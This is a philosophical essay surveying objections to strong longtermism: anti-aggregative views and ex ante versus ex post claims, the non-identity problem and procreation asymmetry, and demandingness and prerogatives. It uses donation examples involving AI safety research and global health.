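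In the other example, Sarah also has $1 million. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which would transfer cash to about a thousand extremely poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. The research has a tiny chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks that, on the most plausible anti-aggregative views, she should choose the cash transfers.

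According to Heikkinen, preventing extinction involves both problems. Any given project is very unlikely to succeed, and if it succeeds, each future person gets existence. Even if existence benefits people, which many philosophers deny, Heikkinen thinks it is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty.

The point about existence seems doubtful. If having a good life is a benefit at all, it is hard to see why it should be smaller than the benefit of escaping poverty within a life. The objection about tiny chances is more serious, but it depends on how we measure the strength of a claim to a benefit that will probably never occur.

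### Whose claim is it?

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) explains the two main answers with a simple case. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them, and nobody knows which, will develop the disease unless each gets a dose as a vaccine.

Judged *ex ante*, each claim belongs to a particular person, and its strength is the benefit to that person multiplied by its probability. Bernard has a claim to avoid near-certain death and each of the others has a claim to avoid a one in five risk of death, so his claim is about five times as strong as any of theirs.

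Under the *ex post* method, a claim belongs to whoever turns out to be affected. Whoever would die without the vaccine has a claim as strong as Bernard's, even though nobody can name that person yet. If there were only a 60 percent chance that one of the five would fall ill, the claim would have 60 percent of its full strength. Both methods use only information available at the time of the choice, but they differ over whose claim it is.

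Johann Frick has a case that favours the ex ante method. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails at random in 1 percent of children. The other kills 10,000 children already identified as having a particular gene, and saves the rest. Either way 10,000 children die, so the ex post method ranks the vaccines equally. Most people would choose the first, which gives every child a 99 percent chance of survival.

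But Curran also describes a case in which the ex ante method looks bad. Exactly one person in a million will die of a disease unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one in a million risk of death. Ex ante, nobody has a claim to the pill, but withholding it means someone will certainly die to spare the others nausea.

### Ten patients and a hundred million strangers

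Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the ex post method doesn't make future people's claims strong, at least for the catastrophes that most worry longtermists, who might hope that it does. Curran argues that this is true even if future people have the same kinds of claims as people alive today.

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and funding the research would halve that risk.

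Reduction in each person's risk: half of 1 in 1 million = 1 in 2 million.

Expected lives saved: 100 million ÷ 2 million = 50.

The research is five times as good as the treatment in expectation. The strength of the claims depends on the method used to assess them. On an ex post method, it also depends on whether the risks to different people are independent or everyone is affected together.

| | Ex ante | Ex post, separate risks | Ex post, one shared risk |
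|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of the patients | 10, each close to full strength | 10, each close to full strength | 10, each close to full strength |
| Claims of the public | 100 million, each 1 in 2 million of full strength | About 50, each close to full strength | 100 million, each 1 in 2 million of full strength |
| Sum of the public's claims | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| What Arthur ought to do, on a partially aggregative view | Treat the patients | Fund the research | Treat the patients |

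An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody. There is a 99.99995 percent chance that the research makes no difference to whether anyone lives, so Arthur can't honestly tell the patients that he expects to save even one life by letting them die. If each person's risk were separate, like the risk of a heart attack, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that letting them die would save about 50 others.

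Only a fully aggregative view treats the three columns alike. Curran thinks Arthur isn't even permitted to fund the research in the first and last columns, which is a much stronger claim than that he has no duty to fund it.

A partial aggregationist could resist this by arguing that the public's claims are relevant to the patients' claims. Curran answers with the *Sacrifice Test*, drawing on Alex Voorhoeve's work. Under this test, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger. You can't permissibly refuse to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches aren't relevant to deaths. You also can't refuse to cross a quiet road to help a choking child because of a tiny chance that a car will hit you, so tiny risks of death aren't relevant to near-certain death.

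This test distinguishes Ruth's original choice from the longtermist one. Suppose the 10,000 people the epidemic work might save all live in one town, so each has a claim to a one in ten chance of escaping death. Nobody is required to run a one in ten risk of dying to save a stranger, so these claims are plausibly relevant to those of the two people the nets would save. If so, the residents' claims outweigh the other two by 1,000 to two in expected lives saved. A partial aggregationist can therefore agree with Greaves and MacAskill that Ruth ought to fund the epidemic work.

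If she gives the $10,000 to AI safety instead, she reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 10 billion, on the 2021 figures. That is roughly the risk of dying in an 80-metre drive. The danger would not justify refusing to drive 80 metres to save a stranger's life, so these claims fail the test.

Ruth wouldn't be rescuing particular people from certain death by donating nets, either. If $10,000 worth of nets protects 4,000 people and saves 2.5 of them, each person's ex ante claim has only about 1/1,600 of its full strength, though this is still about six million times as strong as the claim of anyone the AI gift protects. Curran's example therefore fits a hospital better than it fits most global health charities.

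Aggregationists have a good objection to the ex ante version of Curran's argument. Under this version, Arthur should treat the ten patients even when the risks are separate, although he is practically certain that about 50 other people will die as a result. Each of the 100 million would be wrong to refuse a 1 in 2 million risk to save ten lives, but it doesn't follow that Arthur may impose that risk on all of them. The Sacrifice Test can't account for the 50 deaths because it only compares one person with another.

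The ex post version avoids this objection. A partial aggregationist could try to reverse its verdict by checking relevance *before* discounting the claims. The death of someone in an AI catastrophe is as bad as a patient's death, so the claims would be relevant, and we could add them up and then discount the total. Curran replies with the example of a flight path over a remote island, which would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the island's one inhabitant. If we compared the harms before discounting, the passengers' convenience would be irrelevant to the islander's death, and the route would be forbidden however small the risk. This is a strong reply, because we impose small risks of death for the sake of convenience all the time.

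The strength of a claim depends on how much an intervention reduces the risk, so a claim can be weak even when the catastrophe is quite likely. Curran thinks we can rarely reduce far-future risks by much, though there are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust for later generations. Future people might also have stronger claims if we expected them to be very badly off.

### Volcanoes, votes and vaccines

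The same reasoning counts against some things that governments plainly ought to do. *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran's chapter in the 2025 collection, describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead save one patient, Donald. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet it will almost certainly save nobody. Curran's argument seems to require the government to treat Donald, which Curran admits is hard to accept.

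Curran proposes judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that keeps protecting its people from natural disasters can reasonably expect to save lives eventually, even if no single project is likely to. But with risks as small as this volcano's, it would need about 1,400 separate projects to be more likely than not to save anyone. It is also hard to see why the residents' claims should depend on how many other volcanoes the government protects people from. And if grouping projects is legitimate, longtermists may want to group theirs too. Curran would reply that even a large programme against a rare global catastrophe can't be expected to save anyone. That may be true, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

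Greaves and MacAskill offer different counterexamples. A Briton who fights in the Second World War, a citizen who votes, a protester and someone who cuts their carbon emissions each give any particular other person only a tiny ex ante benefit. In at least some of these cases the person is clearly required to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is the size of the total stakes. They concede in a footnote, however, that none of these people passes up a chance to save many identified lives, so the examples may not resemble a choice between the far future and the near future.

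Heikkinen's answer builds on this difference. On a partially aggregative view, small claims count unless a much larger one competes with them. So you may well have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. Voting might also be a citizen's duty regardless of its effects. Heikkinen grants that the examples may work against views that never aggregate.

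This is convincing about voting and emissions but less so about the war. A soldier risks his life, so his own large claim competes with the tiny benefits to everyone else. If he must fight anyway, many small benefits seem to outweigh one large one. Partial aggregationists need to explain this, and can say that fairness requires him to take his share of a common danger, but total stakes provide a simpler explanation.

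Mogensen rejects the first premise, but he doesn't think aggregation is what makes longtermist duties doubtful. Suppose we can either save one identified patient or vaccinate a population and save millions of unidentified people. If a guaranteed benefit to one person always took priority over small chances of benefit to others, we would have to save the patient, even if the vaccine would save trillions. Mogensen says no one should take this view seriously.

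The vaccination case refutes a rule that always favours the identified person. But it doesn't refute Curran's ex post argument, because we expect the vaccine to save millions of people, who have strong ex post claims. A better test would be a vaccine against a disease that will probably never appear. If the disease had a 1 percent chance of appearing and killing a billion people, it would surely be wrong to save one patient instead of making the vaccine, even though the vaccine would almost certainly go unused. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, intuitions would be much less clear, and the doubt may be about tiny probabilities in general rather than about aggregation.

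Even someone who thinks numbers never matter in themselves can often support mass vaccination. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, considers six people who will need a scarce medicine. One will need the whole supply and the other five will need a fifth each. Some non-aggregationists would toss a coin between the one and the five. But before the six know who will need what, they would all do better to agree to save the five, since this gives each a five in six chance of survival instead of one in two. People alive today can't make a similar bargain with future generations, because they already know they would be on the losing side.

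Moreno recommends focusing on the near and medium term, even though the person with the single strongest claim might at first seem to be in the future. Most people who will ever live haven't been born yet, so the person who could gain most from our help is probably among them, but we have very little chance of helping that person.

Frick proposes a pluralist view to avoid giving one identified life priority over any number of others. On this view, the strongest individual claim is only one of the things that make an act right or wrong, so saving enough lives in expectation can outweigh it. Heikkinen agrees that something like this is needed, and therefore requires in Sarah's case that the AI donation be better in expectation than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly better.

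That is a large concession, because Greaves and MacAskill think the best far-future options *are* overwhelmingly better. So a pluralist might agree that Ruth ought to give her $10,000 to AI safety and still hold that we must free Jones, no matter how many people are watching.

Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against anti-aggregative views instead of accommodating them, since almost every longtermist project conflicts with those views. But full aggregation would commit longtermists to leaving Jones in the transmitter room, and the first premise was supposed to appeal to people who find that unacceptable. Pluralism would let longtermists keep those people's support if they restrict the premise to serious harms and benefits. They would then have to show that a 1 in 10 billion chance of escaping death is a serious benefit.

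## People who will exist only if we choose one way

When Curran weighs the claims of future people, she assumes that they can have claims to our help. Many philosophers doubt this, because almost anything we do for people in the distant future also changes which people will exist, so it may not benefit any particular person.

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, or probably even an hour later, they would have had a different child. Rhys Southan, in a summary of Mogensen's paper, notes that making a stranger pause by crossing a street can change who is born. The new child then delays other people and has children, so the changes spread. After a few centuries, a policy that changes how millions of people work, travel or heat their homes will have led to an entirely different population.

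Suppose such a policy makes people in the year 2400 much happier. Without it, those particular people would never have been born, so they would not have led worse lives. If benefiting someone means making them better off than they would otherwise have been, the policy benefits none of them. Philosophers call the puzzle of how to judge such choices the *non-identity problem*, a name from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

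We can still say that the happier future is better. According to Parfit's *Same-Number Quality Claim*, if two possible populations are equally large, the one with the higher average well-being is better, other things being equal, even if nobody belongs to both. Greaves and MacAskill (2019) focused on raising the average well-being of a future population whose size stays roughly the same, because they wanted to avoid the controversial assumption that adding happy people improves the world. Mogensen grants that this would be enormously valuable but doubts that we are obliged to do it.

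### Hiroko's choice

Hiroko is planning to have a child when she learns that she has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen calls this case *Conception or Delay*. He assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat worse, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Many people think that Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better and that she has a moral reason to wait, but thinks she may have no obligation to.

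He compares her choice with two variants. In one, she can have a blind but otherwise healthy child or no child, and it seems permissible to have the child. In the other, she can have a sighted child or no child, and it seems permissible to have none. So she may choose the blind child over no child, and no child over the sighted child. The puzzle is why she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one.

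This doesn't prove that she may, because permissions don't always form a chain, as the choice between a rescue, a lunch and an afternoon of video games showed. But Mogensen's point is that when a chain of permissions breaks, there should be an explanation, and anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to supply one.

The explanation is easy to find in the burning house case, because a passer-by who carries out one stranger, when carrying out both would be no harder, leaves the other to die for no reason. Hiroko abandons no one if she conceives now, because the sighted child then never exists.

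The sacrifice required of Hiroko does not seem to explain the difference. If the blind child is the only one she can have, a duty not to conceive would deprive her of motherhood, whereas in the original case it would only make her wait. But even if, as Mogensen supposes, she would be equally content as a mother or devoting her time to some other project, it seems that she may have the blind child rather than none. The sighted child's better life is not a sufficient explanation either, since it would plausibly also be better to have a sighted child than no child, and few people think she must do that.

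Elizabeth Harman offers a more promising explanation. On her account, causing someone to exist is enough to harm them if they will suffer pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if their life is well worth living. Hiroko therefore harms the blind child by conceiving in both the original case and the first variant, but only in the original case could she give a child similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen replies that people aren't always obliged to choose such an alternative, and cites the doctor who may save either of two patients although only one faces a painful recovery.

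That reply may not work. Discussing a similar case in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) points out that both patients already exist, and that there is a strong reason to save each of them in particular. These reasons may permit the doctor to save either one, or even make it fair to give each an equal chance. Nobody has a comparable claim to be created, so Hiroko can't defend her choice in the same way.

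### Suffering and missing happiness

Pummer also offers an explanation of the kind Mogensen thought unavailable, based on the complaints people could make against an act from their own point of view. If you don't create Eve, who would have had sixty happy years, she never exists and has no complaint. If you create Zeke, who suffers for sixty years, he has a very strong complaint. This supports the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that the happiness of possible people doesn't require us to create them, but their misery does require us not to.

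Someone whose life is good overall can still complain about part of it. So Pummer holds that any suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while happiness gives only a reason that can make creating it permissible. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her happiness makes it permissible to create her if the alternative is nobody. But if we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, creating Amy would be wrong, because it would add suffering with no extra happiness to justify it.

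The table gives Pummer's verdicts for several versions of the choice. In all of them, it is also permissible to create nobody.

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May we create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | No |
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 40 years of happiness, 1 month of suffering | Only if 20 more years of happiness justify 5 more months of suffering |
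| 40 years of happiness, no suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | No, but this verdict needs a further principle |

On the basic account, Hiroko must wait if the blind child would suffer more and have no extra happiness to make up for it, but she has no duty to wait if the child would merely have fewer good things in life.

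Many people will find the third row hard to accept. Pummer suspects that we can't properly imagine a life without a moment of boredom, pain or disappointment, and so we give Amy complaints she wouldn't have. Pummer also offers a case against the view that having too little happiness is itself a ground for complaint. In this case, opening a fridge for a slice of watermelon would bring someone into existence in a remote place, where she would live for one contented day and die peacefully watching the sunset. If falling far short of a full life were a serious complaint, opening the fridge would be wrong.

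The further principle in the fourth row is that happiness can partly or wholly *silence* the reason that suffering gives against creating a life. If Bobby's extra happiness silences more of that reason than Amy's happiness does, creating Amy becomes the worse-supported choice. But silencing can only reduce a reason to nothing. Once it has, more happiness creates no further requirement, however many years of it there are. So the principle doesn't bring back a duty to make future people as happy as possible, even though every real life contains some suffering.

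Mogensen has another reason to distrust the common verdict on Hiroko. Our intuitions about such cases seem to depend on whether a child would fall below some standard of normality. Few people think Hiroko would have to wait a year to have a child with extraordinary senses instead of ordinary ones. Many think it wrong to conceive a child with the mental abilities of a horse when one could wait and have a child with normal abilities, but nobody objects to breeding a horse instead of having a child. Mogensen doubts that normality can matter this much. But he concedes that we could also make our intuitions consistent by accepting more duties rather than fewer, as Julian Savulescu does.

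If people in the far future are richer and healthier than we are, as Mogensen expects, raising their average well-being will mostly mean that people with very good lives exist instead of people with good ones. The intuition that we must choose the better-off population is weakest in such cases. But the projects that Greaves and MacAskill favour include efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship, and the well-being of people living under one might fall well below any reasonable standard.

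### One child, then a billion

A defender of the stakes-sensitivity argument could accept that Hiroko may conceive now, because the difference in value is small, and still insist on a duty when the well-being of every future generation is at stake. Mogensen answers by imagining that Hiroko faces this choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without delay once, she may presumably do so whenever the choice is similar in all relevant respects, and so she may resolve in advance to do it every time. If each choice loses the equivalent of ten happy years, a billion choices lose ten billion. We can imagine any number of choices, so the plan she may adopt can be worse than the alternative by any amount.

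But an act that is permissible once isn't always permissible every time. On Unruh's account, people must help others often enough, so someone may refuse a particular request for help but may not resolve to refuse every request she gets. Her earlier refusals make the hundredth request relevantly different from the first. Someone who believes in stakes-sensitivity could likewise say that Hiroko's billionth choice is not relevantly similar to her first.

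Curran's defence of disaster programmes also treats a plan differently from its parts, but to justify the plan rather than to condemn it. Curran compares a project to one ticket in a lottery whose prize is 100,000 lives. Buying one ticket may not justify letting a patient die, but buying a great many may. If a plan can have a justification that none of its parts has, a plan could also be wrong even though none of its parts is wrong.

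Mogensen could reply that someone who refuses every request leaves people in need, whereas nobody is worse off because of Hiroko's plan. Each of her children has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed. If the reason to wait has no requiring strength, repetition cannot create any, because a billion times zero is zero. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the requiring strength is zero, and on that assumption the repetition adds nothing to the argument.

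Suppose instead that the reason to wait has a requiring strength of 1 and Hiroko's freedom to decide about her own pregnancies has a justifying strength of 2, so she may conceive now. Both strengths increase when she repeats the choice.

A billion choices by Hiroko: requiring strength 1 billion, justifying strength 2 billion.

One policy decision that affects a billion births, without restricting anyone's freedom to conceive: requiring strength 1 billion, justifying strength from that freedom 0.

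Hiroko may still carry out her plan, but it doesn't follow that a government may choose the worse policy. In Pummer's examples, Amy and Bobby come into existence as adults at the press of a button, so pregnancy doesn't complicate the choice. Creating the less happy of two people who never suffer may still seem permissible, but this intuition is much weaker than the one about Hiroko. It is weaker still if one press of the button determines how trillions of people will live.

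### Lives that justify but do not require

Mogensen explains Hiroko's permission with what he calls the *Non-Requiring View*. On this view, additional lives worth living are good, and happier ones are better. But the fact that an act would create such a life is a purely justifying reason, in Gert's sense. Its justifying strength is proportional to how good the life would be, and it has no requiring strength.

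A couple may therefore decide against having a child, even if they know the child would be happy. They may also have the child even though it would burden them, their existing children and the environment, because the goodness of the new life can justify those burdens.

If a couple knows that any child of theirs would have a life full of suffering, most people think they are obliged not to conceive. Mogensen therefore describes an asymmetric version of the view, the *Non-Requiring View+*, on which good lives give reasons that only justify creating them, but lives not worth living give reasons of requiring strength against creating them. He adopts the asymmetry because it fits such judgements. Pummer's idea that only an existing person can complain gives the asymmetry a deeper rationale.

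Some children will always be born with terrible diseases, so if happiness could offset suffering only within the same life, we would seem to be obliged to bring the human race to an end. On Mogensen's view, the good lives of most people can justify letting humanity continue even though some lives will be miserable. Pummer mostly agrees, and suspects that creating billions of very happy people could justify creating one person who suffers for sixty years as an unavoidable side effect, but does not think that creating any number of *marginally* happy people could.

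The asymmetric view does not require us to create trillions of people for the sake of their happiness, but it could require us to prevent the misery of trillions, provided that their claims add up. In Pettigrew's model of humanity's future, the long happy future adds 10¹⁴ units of expected value and the long miserable one subtracts 10¹².

Halving the chance of the miserable future: a gain of 5 × 10¹¹, with requiring strength.

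Doubling the chance of the happy future: a gain of 10¹⁴, with no requiring strength.

The second project does 200 times as much expected good, but only the first project could be a duty. Restricting the first premise to preventing misery would avoid Mogensen's objection, but it would also lead donors away from the project that is better in expectation.

Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely. If we measure justifying and requiring strength on the same scale, the miserable future gives us a requiring reason against preventing extinction, and the happy one gives us a justifying reason a hundred times as strong in favour. So, considering only future people, we may prevent extinction but don't have to. If the miserable future were likelier than the happy one, preventing extinction could be wrong, unless the interests of people alive today justified it. Pummer similarly holds that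 a 99 percent chance that Amy will have sixty happy years can justify a 1 percent risk that she will have six months of suffering and nothing else.

### The climate reply

Greaves and MacAskill object that this line of thought risks ruling out obligations we do have. Governments clearly ought to take significant action against climate change, but almost all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born. The Stern Review, a report for the British government on the economics of climate change, predicted that the vast majority of the damage would come after 2100. Any policy that limits the damage will also change who those people are. If effects on such people's welfare can't create obligations, it is hard to see how their welfare could oblige anyone to cut emissions.

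McMahan, writing about non-identity and climate change, says no sane person doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause conditions that would expose billions of people and animals to malnutrition, disease and violent death. Mogensen could accept this, because he never denies that there are moral reasons to bring about better lives. But he still has to explain why acting on those reasons isn't optional.

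He could point out that some of the damage will affect people already alive, since a child born this year will be in her seventies in 2100. This supports a duty to do something, but probably much less than if all the damage counted.

Pummer's account explains the duty to cut emissions better than Mogensen's does. In one of Pummer's cases, cutting emissions would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but would result in much better lives for the trillions who will live two centuries from now and beyond. If those lives would be better because they contained less hunger and disease, Pummer's account can require the cuts even though nobody's life would be miserable overall. Mogensen's asymmetric view can't require them for this reason, because it depends only on whether each life as a whole is worth living. It implies that the suffering of a farmer in 2300 who survives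 repeated droughts creates no requirement if her life is still barely worth living. To keep a strong climate duty, Mogensen would need to move closer to Pummer's view.

A critic could also treat climate change as a matter of harm. On Harman's account, emitters harm the people who live through the droughts, even though those people would not otherwise have existed. But a duty not to harm future people through pollution would not oblige Ruth to pay for a telescope, because she doesn't cause an asteroid to hit the Earth by declining to pay.

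The climate reply is therefore strong against anyone who thinks we owe nothing to people whose identities depend on our choices. But all these explanations concern suffering or harm, and most of the value in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate comes from 10²⁴ lives that would be good if they existed. Someone can believe that governments must prevent famines in 2300 but have no obligation to bring those lives about.

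Heikkinen (2022), in *Evaluating strong longtermism*, counts a purely deontic form of the procreation asymmetry among the important objections to strong longtermism. Heikkinen proposes treating strong longtermism as a view about what states and similar actors ought to do, not as a guide to individual morality. This fits the climate example, and it works well if Hiroko is free to choose because the pregnancy and the family are hers. But if she is free because nobody could complain about her choice, the proposal works less well, because the same is true of a finance ministry choosing between two happy populations.

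### Owing something to people who do not exist

Perhaps governments must act because they owe it to future people. The *non-existence objection* is that people who don't exist can't hold rights. Floris answers it by treating future people as "expected persons".

A more common answer is that these people will have rights later. Suppose someone hides a bomb in a school and sets it to explode in twenty years. The pupils it will kill haven't been born yet, but the explosion will violate their rights, and that is enough to make hiding the bomb wrong. Floris objects that on views like this, whether the bomber wrongs the pupils depends on luck. If a caretaker finds the bomb after nineteen years, the bomber still acted wrongly but hasn't wronged the pupils, because no explosion violated their rights. Saying that future people already have rights avoids this result.

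This disagreement makes little difference to what governments must do, because both views prohibit the bomb. The bomb case also does not address the non-identity problem. The pupils might well have existed and lived longer without the bomb, whereas the inhabitants of a hot world two thousand years from now would never have existed in a cooler one.

Here Floris relies on Rahul Kumar's argument that we can owe a duty to someone before there is any fact about who that person will be. A hospital owes tomorrow's emergency patients a working ambulance, whoever they turn out to be. In the same way, we fail to respect the people of the distant future if we ruin their climate for trivial benefits to ourselves.

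The comparison is imperfect because the patient is worse off than she would have been if the ambulance breaks down, while nobody in the hot world is worse off than they would have been. Their complaint has to be that we disregarded them. Pummer counts Kumar among those who have tried to reconcile the procreation asymmetry with a duty to create the happier of two people, but doesn't think this is possible when neither person would suffer.

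A complaint about disregard is easiest to understand when people lack something important. Floris's examples of what we owe distant generations include a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources. Someone born into a world without them could reasonably say that we had ignored her. It would be much stranger for someone with a very good life to make the same complaint on the grounds that we could have arranged for different people to have superb lives instead. These duties set a minimum for how well future people live, whereas the first premise requires something close to the maximum.

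## Personal sacrifice, side-constraints and special concern for the living

Even if benefits to future people can create duties, the second premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument is true only if personal prerogatives are comparatively minor and no serious side-constraints apply in today's most important decisions. Whether these conditions hold depends on the decision.

### Where the money goes, and how much of it

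The premise is most secure for a donor like Ruth, who has already decided how much to give and only has to choose a cause. Greaves and MacAskill treat career choice the same way. They find the premise "slightly less clear" when a person decides how much of her income to give away, or when a society decides how much to spend on the far future instead of on people alive now or in the near future.

Choosing a career seems to belong with the harder decisions. A nurse who retrains as a biosecurity researcher gives up her skills, her colleagues and the work she would have done for the next thirty years. Greaves and MacAskill say that such sacrifices are not close to those that people might have an absolute, or nearly absolute, prerogative to refuse. But a sacrifice can be much smaller than those and still not be minor. If "comparatively minor" means minor compared with the stakes, then almost any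 sacrifice is minor when 10²⁴ lives are at stake, and the first premise is no longer modest.

It is hard to use the argument to work out how much Ruth should give in total. Suppose she earns $50,000 and the good she does is proportional to her gift. Under a 90 percent threshold, she must give at least $45,000 to choose a near-best option. That is a huge sacrifice, so the first premise doesn't apply, and it doesn't imply that she should give $5,000 instead. If we consider only gifts that would be a minor sacrifice, and those go up to $5,000, she ought to give at least $4,500. But this figure depends on where we draw the line for a minor sacrifice, and the argument provides no way to draw it.

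Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is an absolute cap on the sacrifice morality can require, it is implausible that society, or most individuals in rich countries, are near it. They are probably right, but being below a cap doesn't show that one has to do more. Someone who thinks, as Unruh does, that beneficence is limited from the start can agree that we are below the cap and still deny that we have a duty to give more. The reply also leaves open where the cap is and whether what Ruth has already given to the living counts towards it.

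The sacrifice can be tiny when a whole society shares it. Another $1 billion of US spending on preventing catastrophes would cost about $3 per resident. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A government has no personal projects to protect, though its citizens do. But it may have promised them pensions and hospitals, and a serious constraint would more plausibly apply if it broke those promises to pay for the far future.

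### When the future makes the demands

According to the *demandingness objection*, utilitarianism must be false because it requires people to give up too much of their own lives. Philosophers usually discuss this objection in relation to global poverty. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that several of the standard responses to it fail once we take the far future into account.

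Scheffler's response was to let people give their own interests extra weight. In a simple version, Ruth has to do only what maximises this sum:

Her own welfare + (everyone else's welfare ÷ *k*).

If *k* is 1,000, she doesn't have to die to save 900 strangers. But suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, and her death would cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point. That would save just over 100 million lives in expectation, so she may refuse only if *k* is greater than 100 million. If we give 1 percent credence to futures in which humanity spreads to the stars and minds run on computers, *k* may have to exceed 10²⁰ for her to be allowed to refuse, even if her death would reduce the risk by far less.

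Accepting an enormous *k* would excuse too much. Someone whose *k* is 10²⁰ doesn't have to run even a 1 in 12 billion risk of death to save all eight billion people alive today. On the earlier figures for road deaths, she would be allowed to refuse to drive 70 metres to save everyone on Earth.

A cap on required sacrifice avoids this arithmetic only if it stays fixed as the stakes rise. Greaves and MacAskill think that war can override even the prerogative to avoid significant risks to one's life, so they seem to need a cap that can rise. If it rises with expected value, the far future will raise it so high that it no longer limits anything. If it stays fixed, people may refuse a sacrifice slightly above it even when that sacrifice would save everyone alive. A defender could say that the cap rises only when a sacrifice is likely to make a difference, but they would then have to treat Ruth's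 tiny chance of averting extinction quite differently from an ordinary rescue.

Elizabeth Ashford defends utilitarianism by attributing its demands to the state of the world, which she calls "a constant emergency situation". She argues that without extreme poverty, impartial beneficence would leave people free to pursue their own projects. Mogensen answers with an economic model that goes back to Frank Ramsey. In the model, everyone in a generation is equally rich, savings earn a return, and each generation is the same size. In one example, the return is 4 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent per period, and a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor.

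Best share of output to save: (4 − 0.1) ÷ 4 = 97.5 percent.

Nobody in this model is in an emergency, yet every generation must live on a fortieth of what it produces. A more realistic version by James Mirrlees still gives savings rates of up to 50 percent. Giving more weight to gains for poorer people would lower the rate, since later generations will probably be richer than we are, but it would also increase what we owe to people who are poor today. Under one such weighting, someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1 percent fall in the consumption of someone who consumes $360.

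Liam Murphy responds that each of us has to do only our fair share, meaning what we would have to do if everyone else complied. This makes duties to the poor manageable, because a modest gift from every rich person would be enough. Mogensen argues that compliance makes duties to the far future more demanding, because savings do the most good if later generations keep saving, and preventing extinction now does the most good if our successors are careful too. Compliance by people alive today might still reduce what each person has to give, since the best projects for reducing risk could be fully funded long before anyone ran out of income.

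People other than Ruth may also lose something. David Sobel has argued that moral theories which let the rich keep their money are demanding too, because they require poor people to go without help. Mogensen points out that this argument, meant to defend utilitarianism, counts against it if utilitarians should spend everything on the far future. Because of the non-identity problem, few future people would be worse off if we neglected them, whereas a child who doesn't get a bednet may die of malaria. The second premise doesn't account for this child, because prerogatives protect only the person making the choice. The child's loss matters to the argument only if she has a claim to help that limits what Ruth may do.

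### Why the living might come first

There may be a reason to put the living first that doesn't depend on how much we would sacrifice by helping future people. Distance in time doesn't seem to be one. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow". Friendship, kinship and gratitude matter, but we owe a good deal even to living strangers, and if we owed as much to each future person, the claims of a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything. Riedener therefore proposes two reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

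One consideration is authenticity. In one example, Leah teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. On Riedener's account, her life is inauthentic because she acts for the sake of something whose value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener assumes that a good life consists partly of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that in a million years these will take forms we can't imagine. People who can sense magnetic fields might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around them. We can hope that such people will live well, but working for their good is a bit like Leah's teaching, because we can't appreciate the goods in their lives.

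The other reason is that some people's happy lives add more meaning to our own than others' do. Suppose Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises alone. Imani's happy life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because what is good about Imani's life reflects Djamila's care and values. The happy life of someone alive in a million years would add no more meaning to our lives than Imani's adds to Egan's.

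The argument from authenticity seems too strong. A doctor with no ear for music can save a violinist's life, and nobody would think her inauthentic. Much longtermist work also aims to prevent things we understand very well, such as tyranny and everyone's death. The argument from meaning is less vulnerable to these objections, because our influence on the distant future would be just as indirect even if people then lived as we do.

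Riedener thinks these considerations have to be weighed over a whole life. One donation, or even quite a lot of longtermist action, doesn't make anyone's life inauthentic or meaningless, so the considerations give Ruth only a minor prerogative over her $10,000. But if Kaya, a rising politician committed to improving schools in Eritrea, chose her job, spending, free time and vote entirely for the sake of the far future, she would be cut off from nearly everything she can value or directly affect. Riedener holds that morality can't demand such a life and that Kaya therefore has a serious prerogative. Unlike Scheffler's, this prerogative holds however many future people are at stake.

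Riedener's argument goes beyond the demandingness objection, since Riedener would accept that Kaya might have to give up almost everything if she could directly save quadrillions of people alive today. Riedener also applies the argument to governments, and concludes that the United States should help Ukraine for the sake of the Ukrainians even if AI safety spending would do more long-term good. The argument is less convincing for governments, because a government doesn't have a life to make meaningful.

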